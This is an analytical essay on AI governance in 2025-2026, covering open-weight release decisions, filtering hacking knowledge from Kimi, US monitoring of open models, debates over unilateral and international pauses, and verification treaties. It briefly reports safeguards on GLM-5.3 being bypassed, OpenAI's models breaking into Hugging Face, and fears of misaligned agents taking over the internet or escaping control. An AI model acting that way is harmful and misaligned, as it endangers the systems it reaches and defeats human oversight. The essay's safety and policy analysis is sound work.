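Many users choose open models to save money. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, explains that costs fall sharply once an open model can do a given task, so many people pay for closed models mainly for tasks that open ones cannot yet do. It also describes adoption as extremely concentrated, so a restriction that stopped a few developers from publishing their models could affect most users.

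On the tasks in AISI's hacking tests that both models always solved, the closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task at advertised prices and the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. A firm with 10,000 such tasks a month would pay about $90,000 a month more for the closed model. The transfer cost includes only the work of rebuilding the firm's software around another company's service, not this higher monthly bill.

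Some users want independence more than low prices. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines sends no data to the developer, and the developer cannot alter or retire that model. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

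A restriction on only the strongest models would probably not affect any of the three projects, since none of them needs a model that can break into a computer network. Safety researchers are harder to exempt. AISI's own Model Transparency team does some work that requires access to weights, and researchers who study the dangers of strong models need access to those models. A developer could give selected researchers private access, but it would then decide who may examine its product.

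### Release decisions in 2025 and 2026

Several companies changed their release policies in these two years, but not all in the same direction. In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Two days later, it released GPT-5 only as a closed model. On Epoch AI's capability index, the open model scored about 141 and GPT-5 150. The open model was roughly level with o3-mini, which OpenAI had released in January, so publishing it gave away little of the company's lead.

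Meta, long the best-known American publisher of open weights, offered its Muse Spark model only through its own service in April 2026. But by October, Lambert was listing Muse beside Llama among Meta's open-weight families, which suggests the company had changed its release strategy again. Meta could make this change easily because Muse Spark had begun as a closed model.

Alibaba kept its largest Qwen models private until August 2026, when it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. In November it launched Qwen4-Max but kept the weights private, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. The company plans to publish only smaller models from the new family, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026).

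Anyone can still download Qwen3.8-Max, but those copies will gradually become less attractive. According to the forum post, the cost per task on Alibaba's in-house test of office work fell from $4.43 with the old model to $1.67 with the new one. Closing the next model therefore somewhat affects existing users, who must choose between an ageing copy and a service that Alibaba controls. This helps Alibaba's business more than it helps security, because a criminal can keep using an old model for as long as it works.

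Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview from the start, giving it only to selected defenders in April 2026. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. About four months after Mythos Preview was announced, Zhipu published GLM-5.3, which also has strong cyberattack skills. In simulated tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

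Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and gains if customers distrust open models. But the US government's testing centre, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.3 the strongest open model at hacking. The restriction gave defenders months rather than years, and how much those months helped depends on how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities they repaired before August.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

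Moonshot tried to limit Kimi's hacking ability before releasing the model openly, because it could not take the model back afterwards. Its engineers had noticed that this ability grew with further training, although they had not set out to teach it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that they traced the growth to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. They removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

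Moonshot then measured the difference with a test in which a model has to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81% |
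| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but it removed less than 10 of the 57 points that the unfiltered version had gained over Kimi K3. A model that is good at programming can apparently work out much of hacking without specific training. Filtering may work better against skills that depend on specialised facts, such as how to grow a particular pathogen, because general ability is a poorer substitute for such knowledge.

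An attacker could also download DeepSeek's model instead of the filtered one. Filtering by one developer has little effect if a stronger open model is available, so it works best as a standard that every open developer follows.

Filtering the training data has an advantage over training a model to refuse. Removing a refusal restores an ability that is still in the model, but adding missing knowledge requires finding the material and training the model on it. Filtering also lets a developer decide later whether to release an unfiltered version. The developer can offer that version to trusted defenders, or publish it once the software it could be used to attack has been repaired. A developer that releases the unfiltered model first cannot remove the knowledge from copies that are already public.

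Moonshot's principle is that open-weight models should not exceed the hacking ability of models already available. It justified the release by saying that closed models available to customers for at least three months are still better at hacking than K3.1 Pro. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the test is Moonshot's own. The principle also treats open and closed models as equivalent, although a closed model's developer can ban an attacker and Moonshot cannot.

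Moonshot AI also used restricted release as a temporary stage: according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it first sold the model as a service and promised to release the weights by 4 November. If a serious problem had emerged in the roughly 12 days between, Moonshot could still have broken that promise and kept the weights private.

### The American decision to monitor

The United States considered the same problem in 2024, when models were much weaker. President Biden's 2023 executive order had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, for advice on open weights. Its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time but did not rule them out later.

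The NTIA advised the government to collect evidence about the risks, compare it with thresholds, and be ready to restrict models if the evidence justified it. It counted only the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond what closed models and older tools such as search engines already pose.

Under the NTIA's advice, the government could still restrict future models, but not those that developers published while it monitored the risks. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B a week before the report appeared. Being unable to restrict published models hardly mattered if the models of 2024 were as harmless as the NTIA thought, but the same policy becomes riskier as open models get stronger.

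The US government continued to favour open models. A January 2025 export rule applied to the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, and its July 2025 action plan encouraged open models. Mozilla reports that officials debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

The monitoring did take place, but not always in time to affect a release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, and Moonshot had announced the weights for the end of the month, so a government that disliked the results still had about a week to object. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, however, appeared on 17 September, after Zhipu had published the model. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 and found it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American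 models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a voluntary White House framework for reviewing frontier models' cyber risks reportedly leaves out open models.

Officials measure how dangerous open models are, but they have not announced what result would make them restrict one. Restricting publication in the United States also could not have stopped the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu from publishing their models.

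### The case against closing

Opponents of restrictions can point out that an American ban on open weights would currently hold back very little. On 3 December, the best open American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the United States had imposed a ban a week earlier, Ergo would not have appeared on 1 December, but anyone wanting the most capable open model would still have chosen Kimi. Nine of the ten key open releases that Lambert lists from January 2025 to August 2026 were Chinese. After a ban, American firms that want to run their own models might use more Chinese ones, unless the government banned those too.

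A ban would be more effective if China joined it. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max private suggests that Chinese companies may not always want to publish their best work. But as long as one capable developer still publishes, restraint by the others mainly reduces competition.

Restricted release would also concentrate power. Interconnects counts only four substantive providers of closed models, a much less crowded market than that for open models. If nobody could publish a strong model, those few companies would decide who may use the technology, at what price and for which purposes. A government could regulate them, but it could also misuse AI for surveillance or censorship more easily if it had to control only a handful of services. The losses from restriction can also be hard to reverse, because rivals might have gone out of business by the time the models are reopened, even if publishing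 the files takes only an afternoon.

Defenders need strong models as well. Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, says this is overstated because hospitals can't change their methods within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

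Both could be right about different users. A technology company with skilled engineers can use an open model to strengthen its defences almost immediately, while a hospital may wait months for a supplier to update its equipment. Even a four-month restricted release helps the hospital only if the supplier gets access during that time and finishes the repairs.

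## The order and timing of moves

A developer that publishes its strongest model gives up control of the model and part of its lead, because rivals can study the weights and build on them. With a shorter lead, the developer can pause for less time before someone overtakes it. A planner therefore cannot assess the three switches separately. Two of the Waal pathways differed only in the order of their moves, and order could matter as much in AI. In the table, "evidence" means that something similar has happened at least once, and "reasoning" means that nobody has yet observed the effect.

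| First move | Likely effect on a later switch | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Publish strong models | A pause costs the leader more, because its lead is shorter | Reasoning |
| Publish strong models | A law restricting release cannot recall the copies | Evidence |
| Pass a binding law | A pause becomes easier, if the government can already inspect companies and block training | Reasoning |
| Pause voluntarily | Pressure for a binding law may fall | Reasoning |
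| Pause without inspection | If the pause collapses, a second one is harder to agree | Evidence from one case, nuclear tests |

The first effect depends on which company releases its model. A leader that releases its best model gives that work to its rivals. Moonshot and Zhipu are behind the leader, so their releases can bring other trailing companies up to their own level, but not to the frontier. A joint pause may then need to include more companies.

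A law helps with a later pause only if it includes the powers that a pause would need. Lifland supports Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous models, although he expects disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. A regulator set up to test models might not know how a company divides its chips between research and serving customers, so Congress could pass a strict testing law and still need to create a new inspectorate for a pause.

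The timing of a pause also matters. Suppose a company paused on the day the SAFE AI Act passed, and its American rivals needed six months to catch up. The company would lose its lead a year before most of the act applied to those rivals, unless the government used its emergency powers in the meantime.

The best evidence for the last row is Kennedy's refusal to accept another nuclear test moratorium without inspection. The collapse of the first moratorium made a second agreement harder to reach but did not prevent one, since the 1963 treaty banned the kinds of test that other countries could detect from a distance. Secret AI training may be harder to detect. A commentary from the National University of Singapore (NUS) cites Anthropic's warning that training is much easier to conceal than missile silos. It also criticizes Anthropic for calling for a way to pause without specifying what would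 end the pause.

Agreements that include inspections can still collapse. An opinion piece on Singapore Law Watch cites the American-Russian treaty on medium-range missiles, which provided for on-site inspections but collapsed in 2019 after years of mutual accusations. But that treaty dated from 1987, so it had lasted more than 30 years.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

People who agree that a global pause would be best still disagree about what a careful company should do before there is one. In *Against SURA* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticises the view that such a company must stop at once, whatever its rivals do. He calls this view SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". On this view, concerned employees should also resign, and a concerned country should restrict AI even if others don't.

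Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he hopes would last decades. If that fails, he wants the leading safety-minded companies to stay ahead and then pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next, less careful company lasts. They would spend that time on alignment and release a superintelligent AI just before that company caught up. He wants the pause to come late so that researchers can work with AI that is almost superintelligent. He calls the plan dangerous but sees nothing better if the race cannot be stopped.

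His objection to stopping now is that it may ruin the fallback while hardly improving the odds of a global pause. This can be put as a formula. Let $p$ be the chance of a global pause if the careful company keeps going, and $\Delta$ the amount by which stopping now would raise it. Let $A$ be the chance that things go well with a global pause. Without one, the chance is $C$ if the company has kept going and $C'$ if it stopped early. Stopping now is better if

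$$\Delta>\frac{(1-p)(C-C')}{A-C'}$$

The numbers below are invented, with $p$ at 10% and $A$ at 90%.

| Situation | $C$ | $C'$ | Rise in the chance of a global pause needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fallback is fairly promising, and stopping damages it | 50% | 40% | 18 points |
| The fallback is fairly promising, and stopping barely damages it | 50% | 48% | 4.3 points |
| The fallback will probably fail anyway | 20% | 15% | 6 points |

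Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, in effect argues for the second row. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that one company stop its frontier training, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, then resume if the others don't follow. Staff would work on alignment and products in the meantime. The company could define the pause to suit its existing teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with other companies, and adapt it as others joined. Irving thinks Alexander attacked a weaker plan, in which the company can't resume training.

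Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that early stopping damages the fallback. He concedes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that a global pause will probably not happen and that many of the good outcomes come from the fallback. He considers this Alexander's strongest point. But he tentatively expects reasonable forms of stopping and protest to help both plans. If he is right, $C'$ is at least as high as $C$, and any improvement in the odds of a global pause is enough to favor stopping early. He also starts from a different presumption, that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue.

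Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raises a moral objection that the formula doesn't account for. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. He thinks Alexander's fallback fails this test because it amounts to racing by people who consider themselves the good side. The fallback also has a practical problem, because if several companies each believe they are the careful one, they all have a reason to keep going, and the lead they hoped to use may disappear.

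Alexander replied that he would not ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Ben Pace quotes this reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026) but instead compares the companies to two militias, each planning to overthrow the government before the other can. Which comparison fits better depends largely on whether the careful company could control the AI it built, because an AI that escapes control protects nobody, whereas a nuclear arsenal can deter an attack on its owner.

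The AI Futures Project would also stop early, but at the national level. Lifland hopes an American pause would show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. This plan, like Irving's, allows development to resume, so Alexander's criticism of stopping regardless does not apply to it.

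### Will there be a lead to spend?

The fallback works only if there is still a lead at the critical moment. Alexander gives leads of two months and six months as examples. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, predicts that Anthropic's lead will be less than one month.

America's lead over China is probably longer than one American company's lead over another. In a discussion of *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), a commenter noted that an American model first beat Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on Epoch AI's index six months before Kimi came out. Raschka's comparison put the gap at only about two months when the weights were released. Abu Baker concludes that American companies could pause for a month without losing the lead to China, and that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to agree.

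That agreement may require a change in the law. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will require government support. Alexander's fallback therefore depends more on politics than it first appears to. If safety-minded companies cannot lawfully pause together, each can pause only for as long as its own lead lasts.

Even six months would be far less than the many years Lifland thinks are needed. Alexander's hope depends on late research being far more productive, which was also one of the two conditions a later pause needed in Gan's scenario. Nobody has measured how much more productive research would be just before superintelligence.

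Nicholas Decker defends the value of a lead on different grounds. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, he argues that companies can afford expensive precautions only if they are well ahead and have some market power. He says that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so an early stop seems less urgent to him than to Lifland.

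### Would a company stop when the time came?

Alexander accepts that the safety-minded companies might fail to agree on a pause. They would have to do so when their models were worth more than ever and a rival was close behind. The evidence about danger might also be inconclusive, and a company with a month of its lead left could then easily persuade itself that its model was safe enough.

Irving doubts that companies often act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals will do, so he thinks a promise to pause if others do is not necessarily easier to obtain than a pause. His own proposal has a similar weakness, because the company would have to judge whether its rivals had really followed. But it would make that judgement after stopping, so if it hesitated it would stay paused, whereas under Alexander's plan it would keep building.

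Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The training halts of 2026 show that companies will accept short delays, but a halt just before superintelligence would require them to give up far more. Outsiders disagree about what Anthropic is trying to do. CA23 infers from its behaviour that it plans to race ahead and use its lead to work on alignment, much as Alexander recommends. Amodei describes his strategy as setting an example that the rest of the industry comes under pressure to copy, and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

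### Does stopping early persuade others?

Anthropic warned in June 2026 that a company that slowed down alone could make things worse if less cautious developers carried on (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles*, 2026). After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance because experts thought no company could credibly slow down alone.

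Public statements have since moved closer together. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei that development needed to slow down. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails when Anthropic postponed its pretraining in November. A matching delay by OpenAI would be stronger evidence than these statements. The two companies' training halts that summer don't provide that evidence either, because each followed the company's own incidents.

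In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's own racing encourages others to race, and that a company could set a good example from second place. If he is right, part of the lead that Alexander wants to preserve may have a bigger downside than it seems, because rivals speed up in response.

Abu Baker suggests bypassing the companies' leaders. Researchers at all the major developers, ideally including Chinese ones, would strike for two weeks to a month and spend the time campaigning for an international pause. No company would lose ground to another if everyone took part. Abu Baker invites criticism of the idea and acknowledges the personal risk to employees and the difficulty of recruiting participants in China.

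China's response is the largest unknown. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that opposes a global pause, doubts that the major powers would trust one another enough to stop or to let foreigners inspect their advanced hardware and software. It also argues that a moratorium would need every government and every company in the computer industry to comply. A temporary pause in frontier training seems to require less, because only developers with very large clusters can do that training. But the group's point about trust applies even to a pause involving only two countries. An American pause might show China that the United States was serious, or convince it that this was a good time to catch up. Lifland's plan allows for both reactions but would give up some of the American lead.

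### Was 2023 too early?

Amodei argues against the pause proposed in 2023 on the grounds that models were then too weak to act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now learn a great deal from current models about how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

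One reply is that waiting made stopping harder. Anthropic's computing commitments make the change look larger than it is, but other changes are more difficult to reverse. Far more people now depend on AI, and a pause today would leave open models with strong hacking skills in circulation.

This reply works only if a pause in 2023 would have been useful, however little it required giving up. Amodei may well be right that the extra time would have done little for alignment research. But legislators did not need stronger models to start writing laws, and engineers could have begun developing ways to verify a pause. Amodei himself argues that slowing down now would give society more time for public deliberation, and the same would have been true in 2023.

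An early pause could also have done harm. Governments might have written rules for the wrong dangers, and a pause that achieved nothing could have made people less willing to try again. A government could have avoided that risk by preparing inspections and legal powers in 2023 while development continued. In September 2026, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the internet. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act immediately, most of its measures would take effect after that period.

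## Making later switches cheaper, and when not to

A government that raises a dike on the Waal can make a later widening cheaper by keeping the land behind the dike free of houses. In the earlier example, clearing the land in year 40 costs 149 units in today's money if the number of houses keeps growing, and 68 if it doesn't. Reserving the land is therefore worth about 80 units today if the government is certain to widen the river, and about 20 if the chance is one in four. A preparation that costs $c$ pays for itself if

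$$c<p\,(K_0-K_1)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of switching, $K_0$ is the transfer cost without the preparation, and $K_1$ is the transfer cost with it, both in today's money. For the reserved land, $c$ includes the income lost by not building houses on it.

The formula treats $p$ as fixed, but a country that already has the means to pause AI development is more likely to pause. People who oppose a pause therefore have a reason to block even a cheap preparation.

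### Counterparts to the empty land

| Preparation | Cost now | Switch it makes cheaper | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of large computing sites | Paperwork and some loss of secrecy | To a pause | Inspectors know where to go on the first day |
| Means of verifying a pause | Research and new hardware | To a joint pause | Each side can detect cheating sooner |
| Evaluators inside companies | Salaries and a risk of leaks | To binding law or a pause | The regulator starts with experienced staff |
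| Legal powers granted in advance | Political effort and a risk of misuse | To a pause or restricted release | Officials can act without waiting for a new law |
| Contracts that allow for a halt | Higher rent | To a pause | The company can stop paying for capacity it no longer needs |
| Rules that expire unless renewed | Repeated votes and less certainty | Back to voluntary rules or faster development | Supporters need a majority to keep the rule |

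A register becomes harder to compile over time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think governments can easily find data centres with 100,000 AI chips and can probably find those with 10,000, but may struggle to find those with fewer than 100. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 120 in four years.

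Verification devices also take time to develop. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says equipment for monitoring data centres should be ready within one to two years. Scher and colleagues estimate two to five years for chips that inspectors could monitor securely from a distance. Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project wrote Plan A, a proposed American-Chinese slowdown. He estimates that the initial hardware would cost several billion dollars. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview, he estimates that it would add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion centre. Cheaper monitoring would also let a joint pause last longer, as in Gan's model.

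Evaluators who already work inside a company can help the government design a better pause. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future at 95% after a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% after a crude one that only caps computing power, and 20% without any slowdown. The crude version makes no exception for safety research because regulators cannot tell it apart from capability research. These numbers are guesses by one Plan A co-author, but they imply that much of a slowdown's value depends on expertise that governments would need to build beforehand.

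A halt clause is easier to price. Take the earlier contract with 30 months left at $1 billion a month. If the company stops development and can rent out the capacity for 70% of what it pays, it loses $9 billion over the rest of the contract. A clause that let it leave with three months' notice would cut that loss to $0.9 billion. If the chance of a halt is 10%, the clause is worth up to $810 million to the company. But the clause mostly moves the loss to the data centre's owner, who will charge for the risk. The total loss falls only if the owner can find other customers more easily than the company can, or designs the building for several uses.

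Kokotajlo also suggests limiting how companies use their chips, for example by requiring them to use 80% for customers, which leaves 20% for research and development. In the earlier example of a $10 billion cluster, research used 80% of the chips and stopping cost $1.64 billion. If research used 20%, stopping would cost $0.41 billion, because there would be fewer chips to convert. But the company would have paid to convert the others in advance, whether or not a pause followed.

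### A draft agreement that is hard to leave

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ computing operations, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve runs above $10^{22}$. A cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

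Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, countries would have to move all larger chip clusters into declared sites and register them within 120 days, then update the register every 90 days. Companies could keep their chips and continue to run existing models. This would make an agreed restart easier, but it would also help a country that cheats. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips, despite the greater risk, to preserve the benefits of current AI.

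The draft deliberately makes withdrawal difficult. A country must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it later works towards superintelligence, other members may respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

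The halt has no end date. The suggested conditions for lifting it include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, expert agreement that the methods work, and a development project under global monitoring. Members would review the treaty every three years, but the United States and China could each veto changes. Either could therefore keep the halt in force after the other thought it was safe to lift it.

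The veto has the opposite effect on emergency limits. The treaty's technical body could tighten some rules immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. As drafted, the treaty would also require both countries to approve inspections of suspected secret sites, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other country would then have to decide, without seeing the site, whether the refusal was evidence of cheating.

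### Plan A and the danger of a breakdown

The AI Futures Project released Plan A in July 2026, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 without stopping all progress. The United States and China would track down an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips, then move their chips to sites that the other side could audit. Companies would publish their research methods, and the two governments would jointly raise a limit on capability. Development would pause in the mid-2030s, at about the level of top human experts, and the pause could continue indefinitely if researchers had not solved alignment.

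Both countries would keep adding chips under the deal, so a race after a breakdown would be faster than one today. Plan A is meant to prevent this by making the new chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither could defend a site so close to its rival, so if the deal broke down, each would destroy its own chips there before the other could seize them. Both would then be left with smaller reserves agreed in advance.

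The value of this arrangement depends on how dangerous a race would be without any deal. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. Suppose the deal has that chance of breaking down, and the risk of catastrophe is 5% if it lasts.

| Risk without a deal | Risk after a breakdown | Overall risk with the deal |
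|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 52.5% |
| 10% | 30% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 10%, because both sides destroy the new chips | 7.5% |

Someone who thinks a race would probably end in catastrophe should accept the deal even if a breakdown would be fatal. For someone who puts that risk at 10%, the deal does harm if the risk after a breakdown exceeds 15%. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes the same argument and warns that a single project could reach superintelligence within a week if it secretly broke the agreement.

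In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that countries could get from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient sites, although their governments would have demands of their own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds that the plan gives plenty of detail on monitoring and destroying chips but no procedures for making decisions. The two governments would need such procedures to raise the shared limit or end the pause, so without them a restart could be much harder than the plan assumes.

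Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists this as an alternative that could lead to the full agreement later. This approach would let American regulators gain experience before the hardest negotiations, but China would have made no commitments in the meantime.

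### When leaving should be expensive

In the two-period example, a high switching cost was only a drawback, because the same sensible government made both decisions. A later government may care more about the next election, or give in to companies that want to resume. A commitment protects against this only if it is hard to leave.

Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, argue for commitments of this kind in climate policy. They call climate change "super wicked" because time is running out, the people causing it are also trying to solve it, there is no strong central authority, and governments give too little weight to the future. They propose creating path dependence on purpose, with policies that bind future decision-makers. IPPA, an association of policy scholars, describes Cashore's search for policy levers that are "easy to pull" but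 "hard to reverse".

Suppose a country has joined an AI pause. There is a 20% chance that new evidence will show the pause to be unnecessary, in which case leaving brings a gain of 30, and a 40% chance that a government will leave for short-term reasons and cause a loss of 20. The freedom to leave is then worth 0.2 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the country should bind itself to the pause. If the chance of leaving for short-term reasons is only 20%, the freedom is worth 2 and the country should keep it. Exit conditions that depend on evidence could do better than either choice, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence meets them.

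The New Zealand stakeholders who distrusted the later stages of flood defence plans faced a related choice. Suppose a staged plan is worth 100 if the second stage goes ahead and 40 if it doesn't, while building everything now is worth 85. Building now is better if the second stage has less than a 75% chance of going ahead.

The planners had little past experience they could use to reassure these stakeholders. Lawrence and Haasnoot (2016), in *What it took to catalyse uptake of dynamic adaptive pathways planning*, noted that few places had applied the pathways approach, and that most of these examples were large infrastructure projects or national plans. Resilience Challenge's *A decade of dynamic adaptive decision making tools in Aotearoa New Zealand* later reported that governance and funding problems still hindered carrying out such plans. The stakeholders therefore had reason to distrust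 the later stages, even though the method assumes that planners will act when a trigger occurs.

### Committing computing power to safety research

Some commitments do little harm because later information would hardly change the best choice. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that at full speed gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A regulator has to commit to the shares before it knows how productive safety research will be, or how much of what researchers learn will apply to stronger models.

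Gan tests 13 ways safety research might work. In the ten where it does not also advance capability, the rule chosen in advance leaves the risk within 0.28 percentage points of what an informed regulator would have achieved by picking the best fixed shares from the same options. The regulator already knows how much delay and lost service each rule will cause, and the rules rank in nearly the same order in all ten cases.

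When safety work does advance capability, an uninformed regulator can do 5.9 points worse in the main case than an informed one. The company loses less time than expected, and an informed regulator would have used the slack for more safety research.

Fixed shares are not the best possible schedule. The interventions below all take computing power from customers, who lose the equivalent of about two months of service.

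| Rule | Share for safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75.0% |
| Fixed shares | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| One change of shares | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Up to eleven changes | More than a third, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

Early research helps more because it makes every later stage safer. But Gan tested only fixed shares when measuring the downside of committing in advance, so the result does not show that a company can safely commit to one of the better schedules before it knows how safety research works.

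Who should give up the computing power depends partly on what happens to research chips when development ends. If customers can use them immediately, slowing capability research delays that benefit, so it is better to take computing power from customers now. Capability research should contribute too if customers can't use the chips, or if it already uses more than about 64% of the total. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. This suggests that capability research should be slowed, although the figure also includes free users and internal use.

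A company can easily abandon a voluntary pledge to reserve a share of its resources for safety research. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to superintelligence alignment over four years, and it later disbanded the team doing that work. A binding rule would need inspectors who can tell safety research from capability research, which Gan considers difficult. The two are hardest to tell apart when one project does both, which is also when committing early has the greatest downside.

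### Surveillance and concentrated power

Preparations can also create lock-in. A government that knows where every large cluster is and what leading researchers are working on could use that knowledge against its critics. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could be misused this way, but they think the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might control a superintelligence. They propose narrow powers, transparency and shared control between countries. But their draft gives two governments most of the control, and those two might share an interest in keeping others out.

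Monitoring doesn't need to cover private devices, at least for now. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, far too many to link in secret. But if algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, the share would fall below 0.5% within three years. Exempting private devices is therefore safer if governments also restrict research on algorithms, which requires more intrusive supervision of researchers.

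Plan A tries to limit concentrated power by publishing research and leaving each country to regulate its own companies. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that full publication would give outsiders 90% of the information relevant to safety decisions, but would let covert projects use 38% of all progress. Strict secrecy would reduce that share to 7%, but outsiders would get almost none of the safety information. A country that chooses openness to guard against abuse of power therefore has to monitor more carefully for cheating.

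Expiry dates are another safeguard, since an agency whose powers lapse has to justify them again. They can also end a useful rule by accident, as happened when one senator blocked a quick vote to renew America's chemical security programme. A legislature could reduce that risk by scheduling the renewal vote a year before the powers expire, leaving time to overcome a single objection.
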